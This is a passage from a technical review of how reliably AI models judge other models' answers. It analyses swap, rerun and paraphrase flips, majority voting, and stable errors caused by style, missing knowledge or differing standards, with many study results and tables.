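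GPT-6 Astra's whole advantage is in the middle rows of the table. It leads by 13 points where three to five other judges fail, and by 15 points where six to nine do. On JudgeBench alone, those leads are 29 and 42 points. A better judge can gain this much only if there is a right answer to find, which means many of these items must be hard and not just close. In the last row, GPT-6 Astra has no lead and both judges are right far less often than chance, so either they make the same mistake or the label is wrong.

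Flips should also be most common in the middle, where about half of the judge's verdicts are right. Half the verdicts on flipped pairs are wrong, so a judge that is wrong on 0.2% of its verdicts can flip on at most 0.4% of the pairs, and a judge that is right on only 9.6% can flip on at most 19%. In the middle, a judge could flip on nearly every pair.

Li and colleagues also checked which errors were real. One member of their team, without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts, reviewed every item in a subset of 990 that JEV or GPT-6 Astra had got wrong. A language model made a second pass, and one of the paper's authors settled the cases where the two differed. The subset included all 350 JudgeBench pairs, where the results were very different for the two judges:

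| JudgeBench errors | Total | Label confirmed | No clear winner | Reviewer sided with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 75 | 60 | 14 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 5 | 17 | 2 |

Most of JEV's errors were on hard comparisons, where a person, and usually GPT-6 Astra, could identify the right answer. Most of GPT-6 Astra's errors were on pairs with no clear winner, including some where both answers were acceptable. The review depended heavily on one person, and the counts are small. Still, it changes how we should read GPT-6 Astra's flagged share of 6% on JudgeBench, because many of the errors that swapping missed were arguable verdicts on close comparisons.

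The same study gives some indirect evidence about JEV's flips. They happen mostly at low confidence, as described earlier, and low-confidence items are often hard. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 63 of the 96 items that JEV got wrong with a confidence below 0.6.

### Where people disagree

Disagreement among people is a more direct sign that a comparison is close. Jung and colleagues used it to check when their judges declined to give a verdict. They collected three to five human votes on each of a set of Chatbot Arena comparisons and measured the share of votes for the more popular answer. A judge declined when its confidence was too low, with confidence based on simulated annotators rather than flips.

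That share averaged 90.2% where a judge gave a verdict and 81.5% where the judges abstained. The two groups did not differ significantly in how similar the answers were in length or wording, so the judges were not simply abstaining when two answers looked alike.

Abstentions therefore only partly follow human disagreement. If people voted by tossing coins, the more popular answer would still get 69–75% of three to five votes on average. Its share was well above that on the comparisons where the judges abstained, so people must have had a real preference on many of them. People can also disagree because a comparison is hard and some of them miss a mistake in one of the answers. A split vote is good evidence that a verdict is contestable, but weaker evidence that both answers are equally good.

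### Does the range of plausible scores measure difficulty?

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, attach a set of plausible scores to each grade that a judge gives. Four language models rated 240 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The method, called split conformal prediction, has three steps:

1. On half of the summaries, measure how far the judge's score is from the rounded average of the human scores.
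2. Find a distance large enough to cover about 90% of those gaps.
3. For each remaining summary, include every score within that distance of the judge's own.

If the distance is 2, a judge's score of 3 gives the set 1 to 5, and a score of 5 gives the set 3 to 5. The width is the number of scores in the set, and a wide set is meant as a warning that the judge may be wrong.

Across all judges and criteria, width had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the judge's error. Within single criteria, the correlation was much weaker: 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. Most of the pooled correlation therefore comes from differences between criteria. Width helps someone decide which criteria to trust a judge on, but is much less useful for finding the particular summaries the judge has misjudged.

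Different judges also tended to have wide sets for the same summaries. The average correlation in width between judges was 0.32 to 0.38 for three of the criteria and 0.10 for coherence. Gupta and Kumar take this as evidence that width reflects the item's difficulty rather than one judge's noise. That reading is doubtful, because width depends only on the judge's score and a distance that is the same for every summary with a given judge and criterion. For example, with a distance of 2, every score of 3 gets a wide set and every score of 5 gets a narrower one. Two judges that give similar scores will therefore have similar widths, even if neither score is related to difficulty.

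The study's other test measures something closer to a flip. The same four judges compared the summaries in pairs, and Gupta and Kumar looked for cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Only 0.8–4.1% of possible triples formed a cycle, depending on the judge and criterion, but between a third and two-thirds of the source documents had at least one. For coherence, repairing the cycles did not reliably bring the judges' rankings closer to the human ones. This is what we would expect if most cycles involved summaries of nearly equal quality, but with only eight systems to rank, the test could easily miss a small improvement.

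### Does a flip predict error beyond difficulty?

If flips and errors are both more common on difficult items, a flip may only indicate that the item is difficult. We can test this by comparing error rates on flipped and stable items of equal difficulty.

Suppose the judge is right 72% of the time on 100 comparisons that are equally difficult by an outside measure, such as how many other judges get them wrong. JEV is about this accurate on comparisons that three to five of the other judges get wrong. We run the judge twice to see which verdicts flip, then score the verdict from a third run. We don't score either of the first two because, as shown earlier, each would be wrong about half the time after a flip, whatever the difficulty.

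The result depends on how the judge's chance of being right, *p*, varies within the group:

| The 100 comparisons | Third run wrong after a flip | Third run wrong after no flip |
|---|---|---|
| all at *p* = 0.72 | 28% | 28% |
| 44 at *p* = 1, 56 at *p* = 0.5 | 50% | 19% |
| 90 at *p* = 0.8, 10 at *p* = 0 | 20% | 31% |

When every item has the same *p*, a flip adds no information beyond the difficulty measure. When the judge knows some answers and guesses the rest, flips help identify the guesses. When the judge is always wrong on a few items, those items never flip, so its verdict is less likely to be wrong on items that do.

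This design works for resampling but needs more care when swapping the order of the answers, because position bias is the same on every run. If that bias decides the verdict, a third run in either order will still be wrong about half the time.

No published study appears to have made this comparison for AI judges. Yorke has 17 runs of each prompt but almost no labels. Li and colleagues have labels and plenty of other judges to measure difficulty with, but their test of identical repeated requests covered only 48 examples, and JEV didn't change its verdict on any of them. So far, the evidence supports using a flip as a warning, but doesn't show that it adds anything to a good estimate of difficulty.

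Counting how many other judges fail on an item also mixes hard items with close ones, since judges can miss the label on a close item because it is arbitrary. A benchmark could separate the two by pairing a right answer with a wrong one for each checkable question, and also pairing two right answers. If a judge flipped on a right-wrong pair, at least one of its verdicts would be wrong, while a flip between two right answers would mostly be harmless. Tan and colleagues sampled several answers to each question when they built JudgeBench, so some of these pairs could come from existing data.

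## Do swapping, resampling and paraphrasing flag the same errors?

For JEV, swapping and resampling mostly flag different errors. Li and colleagues ran it on the 350 JudgeBench pairs in more than one round, and seven of its verdicts changed between rounds. Each change turned a right verdict into a wrong one or the reverse. JEV's total score moved by only one item, so four changes must have gone one way and three the other. The rerun flagged three or four of JEV's 75 errors, or about 5%, while reversing the order of the answers flagged 23 (31%).

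The rerun missed at least 19 of the errors that the swap flagged. Together, the two tests flagged at most 27 of the 75 errors.

The result is similar with four answers to choose from. When Li and colleagues repeated 100 such prompts four days later, JEV gave the same verdict on 99 of them. When they rotated the answers instead, any two rotations disagreed on about 7% of prompts.

No published study appears to report how many of the same errors all three tests flag. Most studies that rerun the judge have no correctness labels, so they show which verdicts change but not which are wrong.

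### What ten identical requests reveal

*Pinned and Still Unstable* gave four judges each comparison ten times at temperature zero. The Arena-Hard part has 5,000 comparisons because, for each of 500 prompts, answers from ten models were each compared with the same baseline answer. The middle column below is the first figure divided by the last.

| Judge | Two runs disagree | Items that waver in ten runs | Two runs disagree on a wavering item |
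|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.4% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 9.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 13.7% | 38% |

Sonnet 4.5's verdicts changed about 40 times as often as Haiku's, almost entirely because they changed on more items. On items where a judge's verdict changed at all, the two judges were about equally inconsistent.

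If every wavering item had split 9–1 over its ten runs, the last column would be 20%. Only 26% of Gemini's wavering comparisons split that way, and half split 7–3 or closer. Most of the instability therefore comes from a minority of items on which the judge has no firm verdict, rather than from rare slips spread across all items.

Haiku's near-perfect consistency may not carry over to other settings. Norman and colleagues also ran Haiku 4.5 at temperature zero, and about 4% of its MT-Bench verdicts were inconsistent with its other runs. The two studies used different prompts and services. Norman and colleagues also turned response caching off, while *Pinned and Still Unstable* did nothing to stop the service from reusing stored answers, which would conceal some flips.

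The baseline answer always came first in the main experiment, so a preference for one position could not cause a flip. A pilot on 80 prompts reversed the order, and Haiku's reruns disagreed almost equally often in both orders (2.86% and 2.89%). The same model also won overall in both orders, and the paper concludes that position bias is ruled out for this pair of models. That conclusion is too strong, because neither result shows how many individual verdicts changed with the order. A judge can be equally consistent across reruns in each order and still change its verdict when the order is reversed.

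*The Coin Flip Judge?* has the opposite problem, because its reruns include swaps. Two small OpenAI judges compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, and the researcher randomized the order of the answers in each run. On average, 13.6% of runs went against the majority verdict.

At temperature zero, GPT-4.1-mini's average flip rate fell only to 7.9%, and one question still split 50–50. The paper attributes the remaining flips to variation in the hosted service. But if this test also randomized the order of the answers, as the main one did, a judge that always chose the first answer would also split about 50–50. These flip rates are therefore best read as the combined effect of noise and answer order.

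### A clean rerun does not promise a clean swap

Norman and colleagues ran 17 judges three to five times per item at temperature zero and separately compared the two answer orders. The table shows some of their results. Test–retest reliability is Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between runs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

| Judge | MT-Bench: test–retest | Swap flips | JudgeBench: test–retest | Swap flips |
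|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.979 | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.915 | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.978 | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 0.896 | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.974 | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 0.933 | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.878 | 15.6% |

Of the judges tested on MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B and MiniMax M2.7 differed most in test–retest consistency, but swapping the order of the answers changed almost the same share of their verdicts.

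Across all 17 judges, the rank correlation between consistency on reruns and consistency on swaps is 0.24 on MT-Bench and 0.48 on JudgeBench. Without Qwen, an extreme case, these rise to 0.48 and 0.75. Some correlation is inevitable because a swap is also a fresh run, so the noise that changes verdicts on reruns can change them on swaps too. A judge that is inconsistent on reruns will therefore usually look inconsistent on swaps, but one that is perfectly consistent on reruns may do well or badly on swaps.

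The rerun rate also helps us interpret the swap rate. Qwen's repeated runs on JudgeBench disagreed on at most about 3% of items, so nearly all of its 36.7% swap rate must come from the order of the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repeated runs disagreed on roughly 1–2%, so noise could account for much of its 2.0% swap rate, and it may have little or no position bias.

Qwen was wrong on about 35% of JudgeBench pairs. If half of the verdicts on flipped pairs are wrong, one rerun could flag at most about 4% of its errors, compared with roughly half for a swap.

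### Rewording the instructions

Li and colleagues tested repetition and rewording on the same 48 examples, 16 each from RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval. They sent each judge the original request two more times, and once with a paraphrased rubric (the instructions that tell the judge what to look for). JEV changed none of its verdicts in 96 repeated requests but changed four of 48 with the paraphrased rubric.

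The zero partly reflects the small sample, since 2% of JEV's JudgeBench verdicts did change between the two collection rounds. The other judges help put the four changes in context:

| Judges | Changed on repeat | Changed on rewording |
|---|---|---|
| JEV, Qwen3 32B, GPT-4.1 mini | 0 of 288 | 9 of 144 (6.3%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B, Qwen3.6 27B, Qwen3.8 27B | 20 of 268 (7.5%) | 9 of 136 (6.6%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 192 | 0 of 96 |
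| All fifteen language models | 37 of 1,420 (2.6%) | 28 of 712 (3.9%) |

Rewording exposed instability that repeated runs had not shown in the first row's judges, but it changed no more of the second row's verdicts than sending the same request again. Each paraphrase is also a fresh run, so its flips are evidence about the wording only if they occur more often than flips on identical reruns. They did in Yorke's larger experiment with eight sets of instructions.

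Few studies check paraphrase flips against labels. The closest is *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), which compares models' answers before and after changing how the items were presented. In two of its three datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

Across the three datasets, wrong answers were between 1.6 and 5.4 times as common among flips as among all answers. On MNLI, 823 of 1,524 flips (54%) started from a wrong answer, and on SNLI 578 of 1,127 (51%) did. Both shares are close to the half we would expect with only two possible verdicts.

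The flips were a useful warning, but replacing the first answer with the second would not have improved accuracy. On MNLI, about 699 answers went from wrong to right and 701 from right to wrong. On SNLI, about 525 went from wrong to right and 549 from right to wrong.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested a different change, rewording the material being judged. Judges had to find the step at which a chain of reasoning went wrong, before and after another model reworded that step. GPT-4.1 was right on 174 of 285 records before the rewording and 178 after it, and Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 167 and then 168. The judges' accuracy evidently did not depend on the exact wording. But similar totals are weak evidence that the individual verdicts stayed the same, because changes in opposite directions cancel out, as they did when JEV was rerun.

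A judge can also pass a paraphrase test because the instructions have little effect on its verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a different paper from Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench study, tested this by reversing the meaning of the rubric. It used 1,000 health conversations with answers from Gemma and Llama models. Reversing a criterion should reverse the verdict, but the judge's verdict reversed for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's.

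A judge that keeps its verdict when the criterion is reversed will probably also keep it when the criterion is only rephrased. Stability under a paraphrase is therefore more reassuring if the same judge changes its verdict when the criterion is reversed.

### How many reruns does it take to see an item waver?

In the earlier model, where each run is independently right with probability *p*, all *k* runs agree with probability

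*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*.

One minus this is the chance that at least one run dissents:

| Split between verdicts | 2 runs | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50% | 75% | 94% | 99.8% | 6 |
| 70–30 | 42% | 63% | 83% | 97% | 9 |
| 80–20 | 32% | 48% | 67% | 89% | 14 |
| 90–10 | 18% | 27% | 41% | 65% | 29 |
| 95–5 | 10% | 14% | 23% | 40% | 59 |
| 98–2 | 4% | 6% | 10% | 18% | 149 |

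A few runs are enough to find most of the items on which the judge's verdicts split about evenly. It takes far more runs to find the items on which the judge usually, but not always, gives the same verdict. If a judge is wrong nine times in ten on an item, five runs will all give the same verdict more often than not.

More runs catch more flips, so flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs are not comparable. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard, two runs would flag about 4.9% of comparisons, while ten runs flagged 12.5%. At temperature zero, the judge may give the same verdict on many of the remaining items no matter how many times it is run.

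*The Coin Flip Judge?* measured how many votes it takes to reproduce the majority verdict from all 50 runs. A single run matched that majority 86.6% of the time, three votes about 90%, and 11 votes 95%. On the less stable half of the questions, reaching 90% took 15 votes, and 50 were not enough for 95%.

The paper describes the remaining mismatches as incorrect outcomes, but they are mismatches with the judge's own majority verdict, not with a label. A judge that gives the same wrong verdict every time would therefore score 100% with one vote.

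### What does voting over reruns gain?

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) compared repeated verdicts with human labels. Three open-weight judges decided whether news summaries were factually consistent with their source articles. Krippendorff's alpha for each judge's agreement with itself over three runs, with the same prompt and sampling switched on, was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and 0.79 for Qwen3 32B.

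The next table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries. The last column is a rough calculation of what three votes would achieve if the judge's errors were independent from run to run.

| Judge | One sampled run | Sampling off | Majority of three | Three independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% | 63.5% |
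| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% | 89.0% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling makes a judge more consistent but reduces its agreement with people. Agreement is only 0.2 to 0.7 points lower than with a single sampled run, which is no larger than the ordinary variation between runs, but 1.4 to 3.0 points lower than with a majority vote. The reduction therefore comes mainly from no longer being able to combine different verdicts by voting.

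Voting helped all three judges, but DeepSeek and Qwen gained much less than they could have if their errors were independent. Qwen gained 1.2 points of a possible 9.6.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* explains the shortfall with the model mentioned earlier, in which the chance of a correct vote varies between items. It draws that chance from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, whose mean is the judge's accuracy *p* and whose spread depends on the error correlation ρ. For three votes, the model's formula simplifies to

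gain in accuracy = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) × (1 − ρ)² / (1 + ρ).

The first part is the gain from independent votes, and the fraction is how much of it survives the correlation. For a judge that is right 80% of the time:

| Correlation between runs (ρ) | Gain from three votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 points |
| 0.3 | 3.6 points |
| 0.5 | 1.6 points |
| 0.7 | 0.5 points |
| 0.95 | 0.01 points |

Voting helps only on items where the right verdict is more common but not unanimous. High correlation leaves few such items, so the gain shrinks quickly.

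Reruns are also less useful for voting than for flagging. With an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.7 between runs, a single rerun flags 24% of the errors, but a majority vote over three runs removes only about 2.5% of them.

The paper's juries, each made up of repeated samples from one judge at temperature 0.7, fall in the lower half of this table, with correlations of about 0.7 for MiniMax models and 0.95 for Qwen3 models. Predictions of the juries' accuracy were off by a median of 7.8 points when they assumed independent votes and 0.8 points when they allowed for the correlation.

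The paper's own example of a small gain is weaker evidence. Qwen3 1.7B was right on 46.3% of LLMBar items with one vote, 47.5% with three, and 48.2% with five. Voting does little to improve accuracy when a judge is right less than half the time, and three independent votes would have lowered this judge's accuracy to about 44.5%.

Combining the two answer orders works better than combining reruns when answer order causes the errors. Li and colleagues tested whether averaging over both orders improved each judge's accuracy. After correcting for testing 18 judges, they found a significant gain only for Gemini 3 Flash, which had a strong bias toward the second answer. Its accuracy rose by 6.1 points on 270 JudgeBench pairs.

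## Which errors stay hidden behind stable verdicts?

Voting over reruns can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time, and for most judges swapping the order of the answers reveals less than half of the error. Researchers have studied repeated mistakes most closely in question answering, where a model gives its own answer instead of judging someone else's.

### Sixteen identical wrong answers

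Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer a *self-consistent error* if the model keeps giving it. (A different Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench.) The model answers each question once at temperature zero and 15 more times at temperature 0.5. Two answers count as the same if each implies the other. If all 16 answers are the same and wrong, the error is self-consistent. Every other wrong answer is an inconsistent error.

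This definition is strict because a model that gives a wrong answer 90% of the time will give it in all 15 samples only about one time in five (0.9¹⁵ = 0.21). The inconsistent group therefore includes many errors that a single rerun would usually miss.

The researchers counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors for nine Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

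The count can stay steady while the errors change. A larger model may learn the right answer to some questions but settle on a wrong answer to others where a smaller model wavered. Faulty reference answers would also produce a steady count, because a model that always gives the true answer would be marked consistently wrong on those questions at any size.

Judges show a similar pattern on RewardBench, as described earlier, but not on JudgeBench, where newer OpenAI judges got fewer pairs wrong in both orders. Better models can avoid stable errors, at least on questions where careful working helps.

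### What the definition guarantees

Tan and colleagues then tested how well four warning scores separate each kind of error from correct answers. They used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets. The table gives the range of AUROC over the eight combinations.

| Warning score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy across samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
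| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The entropy score is calculated from ten sampled answers grouped by meaning. It is zero if all ten fall into one group and rises as they spread over more groups.

Entropy does poorly on self-consistent errors partly because of how the researchers chose those errors. They picked errors on which the samples agreed, so the entropy is bound to be close to zero, and no correct answer can score below zero. If every such error scored exactly zero, and a share *u* of the correct answers did too, the AUROC would be *u*/2, which is never above 0.5. A value of 0.45 would then mean that 90% of the correct answers were also unanimous. Two of the eight values are slightly above 0.5, so a few errors must have had some entropy.

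The other rows are more informative. The model's judgment of its own answer and the probe both did worse on self-consistent errors, although the definition of these errors doesn't require either to fail. Average token probability is an intermediate case, because an answer that the model always gives will often have a high probability.

The probe is a small network trained to predict errors from the model's internal activity. It still did far better than chance, so repeated mistakes leave some trace in that activity. But part of what the probe learned was specific to one set of questions. When the researchers trained it on one set and tested it on the other, its AUROC for self-consistent errors fell to 0.69–0.79.

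### Consistent answers to hard questions

Ding's audit tests how well agreement between runs predicts whether an answer is right on difficult questions. It uses 265,000 samples from three OpenAI models, with questions from GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition where each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. For each question, Ding compared the share of the 50 runs that gave the most common answer with whether that answer was right. The rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark.

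A correlation with a yes/no outcome can't reach 1, so these numbers look worse than they are. If a share *m* of the majority answers is right, and we ignore ties, a rank correlation of ρ corresponds to

AUROC = 0.5 + ρ / (2√(3*m*(1 − *m*))).

The lowest correlation, for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, works out at about 0.62. The highest, for GPT-4.1 mini on AIME, comes to about 0.87.

GPT-4.1 did badly because it was so consistent. It reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of its GPQA entries and was wrong on 48% of those entries. On the same questions, GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement on only 62% of entries and was wrong on 36% of those. GPT-4.1 mini was also right slightly more often overall (52% against 48%), so GPT-4.1 was more consistent without being more accurate.

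In a separate comparison, GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement on 59% of its GPQA entries whether or not it was asked to reason first, but reasoning lowered the error rate on those entries from 39% to 28%.

Ding also did a small check on newer models, running each of 48 GPQA questions ten times. Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong on 36% of the questions where at least 80% of its runs agreed, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20%. The correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.44 for Opus and 0.74 for Sonnet. The reliability of a consistent answer may therefore differ a lot even between two models from the same company.

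Some of the consistency on GPQA came from the order of the options. Ding ran each model on 48 questions, 50 times with the original order and 50 times with each of two random orders. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, compared with the 25% expected from an even spread.

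If these questions are typical, GPT-4.1 answered at least a fifth of them (77% minus 56%) consistently only because the options stayed in the same order. Resampling would make those answers look stable, but reordering the options would change them.

### From answering to judging

Neither study had a model judge other answers, so their percentages don't apply directly to AI judges, but the mechanism probably does. A judge often has to answer a checkable question itself before it can compare two answers to it, and if it gets the question wrong, it will tend to favor an answer with the same mistake. The risk is greatest when the same model writes and judges the answer, because the wrong answer may then be one that the judge would give every time.

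A judge's wrong runs can also agree simply because it has few verdicts to choose from. On AIME, there are about a thousand possible wrong answers, so a model that is often wrong usually disagrees with itself. GPQA questions have only three wrong options, and agreement was a worse guide to correctness on GPQA than on AIME in all six of Ding's combinations of model and prompt. A judge choosing between A and B has only one possible wrong verdict, so runs that go wrong for unrelated reasons still agree.

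A model may judge answers well on some questions that it would always answer incorrectly itself, because as a judge it is shown the right answer, and recognizing a correct solution is often easier than producing one. Many comparisons, such as which of two travel blogs is better, don't depend on a single fact. Any stable errors there probably come from the judge's preferences.

Studies of judges suggest three main causes of stable error: attraction to style, missing knowledge, and a standard that differs from the raters'.

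### Attraction to style

RM-Bench shows the effect of style most clearly because it includes concise and elaborate versions of the same answers. Li and colleagues measured how well JEV's confidence, averaged over both orders, picked out its errors. The AUROC was 0.87 when the better answer was more elaborate, 0.84 when the styles matched, and 0.76 when the worse answer was more elaborate.

These figures measure confidence rather than flips, but they also show stable errors. If JEV's average probability for an answer is at least 0.9, its probability must be at least 0.8 in each order, so the verdict can't have flipped. Every error in the next table is therefore stable under a swap. Each row starts from 1,500 pairs.

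| More elaborate answer | Pairs with confidence of 0.9 or more | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The better one | 909 | 14 (1.5%) |
| Neither | 839 | 25 (3.0%) |
| The worse one | 720 | 57 (7.9%) |

JEV's most confident verdicts were more than twice as likely to be wrong when the style was misleading as when the styles were matched. Its confidence was still useful, though. The error and flip rates given earlier imply that JEV was wrong in both orders on about 280 of the 1,500 misleading pairs, and its confidence was 0.9 or above on only 57 of those. Setting aside pairs with confidence below 0.9 would remove about four-fifths of the stable errors, but also more than half of all the pairs.

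Other judges differ widely in how much accuracy they lose when the worse answer becomes the more elaborate one. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%, while the reward model Skywork's fell from 87.3% to 70.6%. Swapping the order of the answers never changes Skywork's verdict, so it would reveal none of these extra errors.

On JudgeBench pairs whose answers differed noticeably in length, JEV chose the longer answer 46% of the time, and the longer answer was correct 50% of the time, so style doesn't simply mean length.

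### Missing knowledge

As explained earlier, a judge that believes something false tends to repeat its error, while one that is only guessing often flips.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, show that a judge's own belief can override the reference answer it is given. They gave thirteen judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate matched the reference. In half of the tests, they had replaced the reference with a false answer. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the false reference was "Bing Russell". A judge rejected the candidate answer "Bing Russell", even though it matched the reference, because the real answer is Shere Khan.

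On the science questions, GPT-4o accepted only 14% of the candidate answers that matched a randomly chosen false reference. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared when the researchers instead used the judge's own answer as the reference. The judges could follow the instructions, but often didn't when the reference contradicted their own answers.

Voting didn't solve the problem. When GPT-4o reasoned before judging, the false references lowered its accuracy on the science questions by 66.2 percentage points with one run and 65.4 with a majority vote. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the drops were 40.3 and 42.7 points. We would expect this if most of the wrong verdicts were stable. But gains from voting on some items could also have offset losses on others, and Lee and colleagues don't report how often individual verdicts repeated.

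These verdicts may not be mistakes in the ordinary sense, because overruling a false reference is often sensible. The practical danger is that a fact has changed since the judge's training, so the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date. In these tests, the judges accepted a changed reference more often when the fact was one that changes quickly. The newer GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on the science questions, compared with 48.7 for GPT-4o under the standard prompt.

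A judge may have all the relevant facts and still fail to work out the verdict. Li and colleagues found that JEV was right on 68.4% of logic puzzles, against 95.9% for GPT-6 Astra, while the two scored about the same where a judge could read the verdict directly from the text. JEV's confidence was usually low when it got such questions wrong. An exception was pairs that test explicit formatting instructions, where its confidence had an AUROC of only 0.57, compared with 0.69–0.81 on pairs about knowledge, mathematics and code. One likely explanation is that JEV missed the broken instruction, since a fault that a judge doesn't detect would not lower its confidence.

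The item may also lack the information a judge needs. In another test, three judges (JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4) had to spot made-up claims in longer texts. They agreed with 69–70% of the human labels on 400 summaries when they had the source document. On 200 general responses with no source, they agreed with 53.5%, 54.0% and 56.0%, when guessing would give 50%.

The judges were no less confident when they had no source to check against. Their average confidence on the 200 responses was 0.91, 0.94 and 0.96, and JEV's confidence had an AUROC of 0.498, so it was no better than chance at identifying errors. The two sets of texts also differ in content and in where their labels came from, so the missing source may not explain the whole difference.

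These are confident errors, but the study doesn't show directly that they are stable, because a judge that sees one response has no order to swap and the study's repeated requests used other items. On pairs, though, JEV almost never flipped at this level of confidence, so reruns would probably reveal few of these errors.

### A standard that differs from the raters'

Some judges rank or score answers by a different standard from the people who supplied the labels. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) tested two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 300 answers written by a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is very small by current standards. Each judge scored every answer three times on a scale of 0 to 100, using the same instructions each time. Nine people scored the same answers.

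| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

LLaMA was the more consistent but less accurate judge. It changed its score on only about eight of the 300 answers. Flagging those answers would catch less than a tenth of its total error, even if it had been wrong by the full 100 points on all eight.

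Much of LLaMA's error came from scoring answers too high, by an average of 23 points. With a pass mark of 50, a judge that adds 23 points will pass an answer that people score at 35 on every run. Subtracting 23 points from every score would correct the average but wouldn't change the correlation of 0.275, so the judge must also have ranked the answers differently from the raters.

A different standard can't fully explain that ranking. LLaMA's correlation with the human scores was 0.59 on factual questions but only 0.03 on mathematics, which looks more like an inability to check the solutions. Adjusting for length changed both judges' correlations by less than 0.03, so length explains little of the disagreement.

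Tiwari's raters agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs, so noisy ratings can't be the main reason for the gap. That correlation is unusually high for nine people using a 100-point scale, so they may have shared a way of scoring that the instructions to the judges didn't capture. The study is small and tests weak judges, but it shows that a judge can repeat itself almost perfectly and still agree poorly with people.

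A wrong label and a judge with a different standard can produce the same disagreement. In a set of 240 HaluEval answers, where judges check an answer against supplied evidence, JEV disagreed with 30 of the labels and GPT-6 Astra with 32. After human reviewers corrected the labels, only 10 of JEV's errors and 4 of GPT-6 Astra's remained. The reviewers mostly examined items where at least one of the two judges disagreed with the label, so they would have missed most of the wrong labels that both judges accepted. Even so, when the judges are strong and the questions are easy, wrong labels can account for most of the stable errors counted.

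### Separating the causes

A stable error can have more than one cause. A judge that can't tell which of two programs works may choose the better-presented one every time. RM-Bench helps separate the effect of style from missing knowledge by showing how often a judge is wrong when style isn't misleading it. The table gives error rates from single calls.

| Task | JEV: styles match | JEV: worse answer more elaborate | GPT-6 Astra: styles match | GPT-6 Astra: worse answer more elaborate |
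|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% | 22.6% |
| Code | 27.4% | 32.4% | 10.0% | 10.6% |
| Mathematics | 19.9% | 26.8% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Requests to refuse | 2.8% | 3.1% | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Requests to answer | 10.5% | 19.6% | 11.9% | 10.0% |

These rates include errors that a swap would reveal, but about four-fifths of JEV's errors on the misleading pairs were stable.

JEV makes about the same number of errors on misleading chat pairs as on misleading code pairs, but for different reasons. In chat, its error rate rises by 19.5 points when the worse answer is the more elaborate one, so style accounts for more than half of the errors. In code, it rises by only 5 points. Most code errors occur even when the styles match, and GPT-6 Astra avoids many of them, so JEV's main problem there is working out which program is correct.

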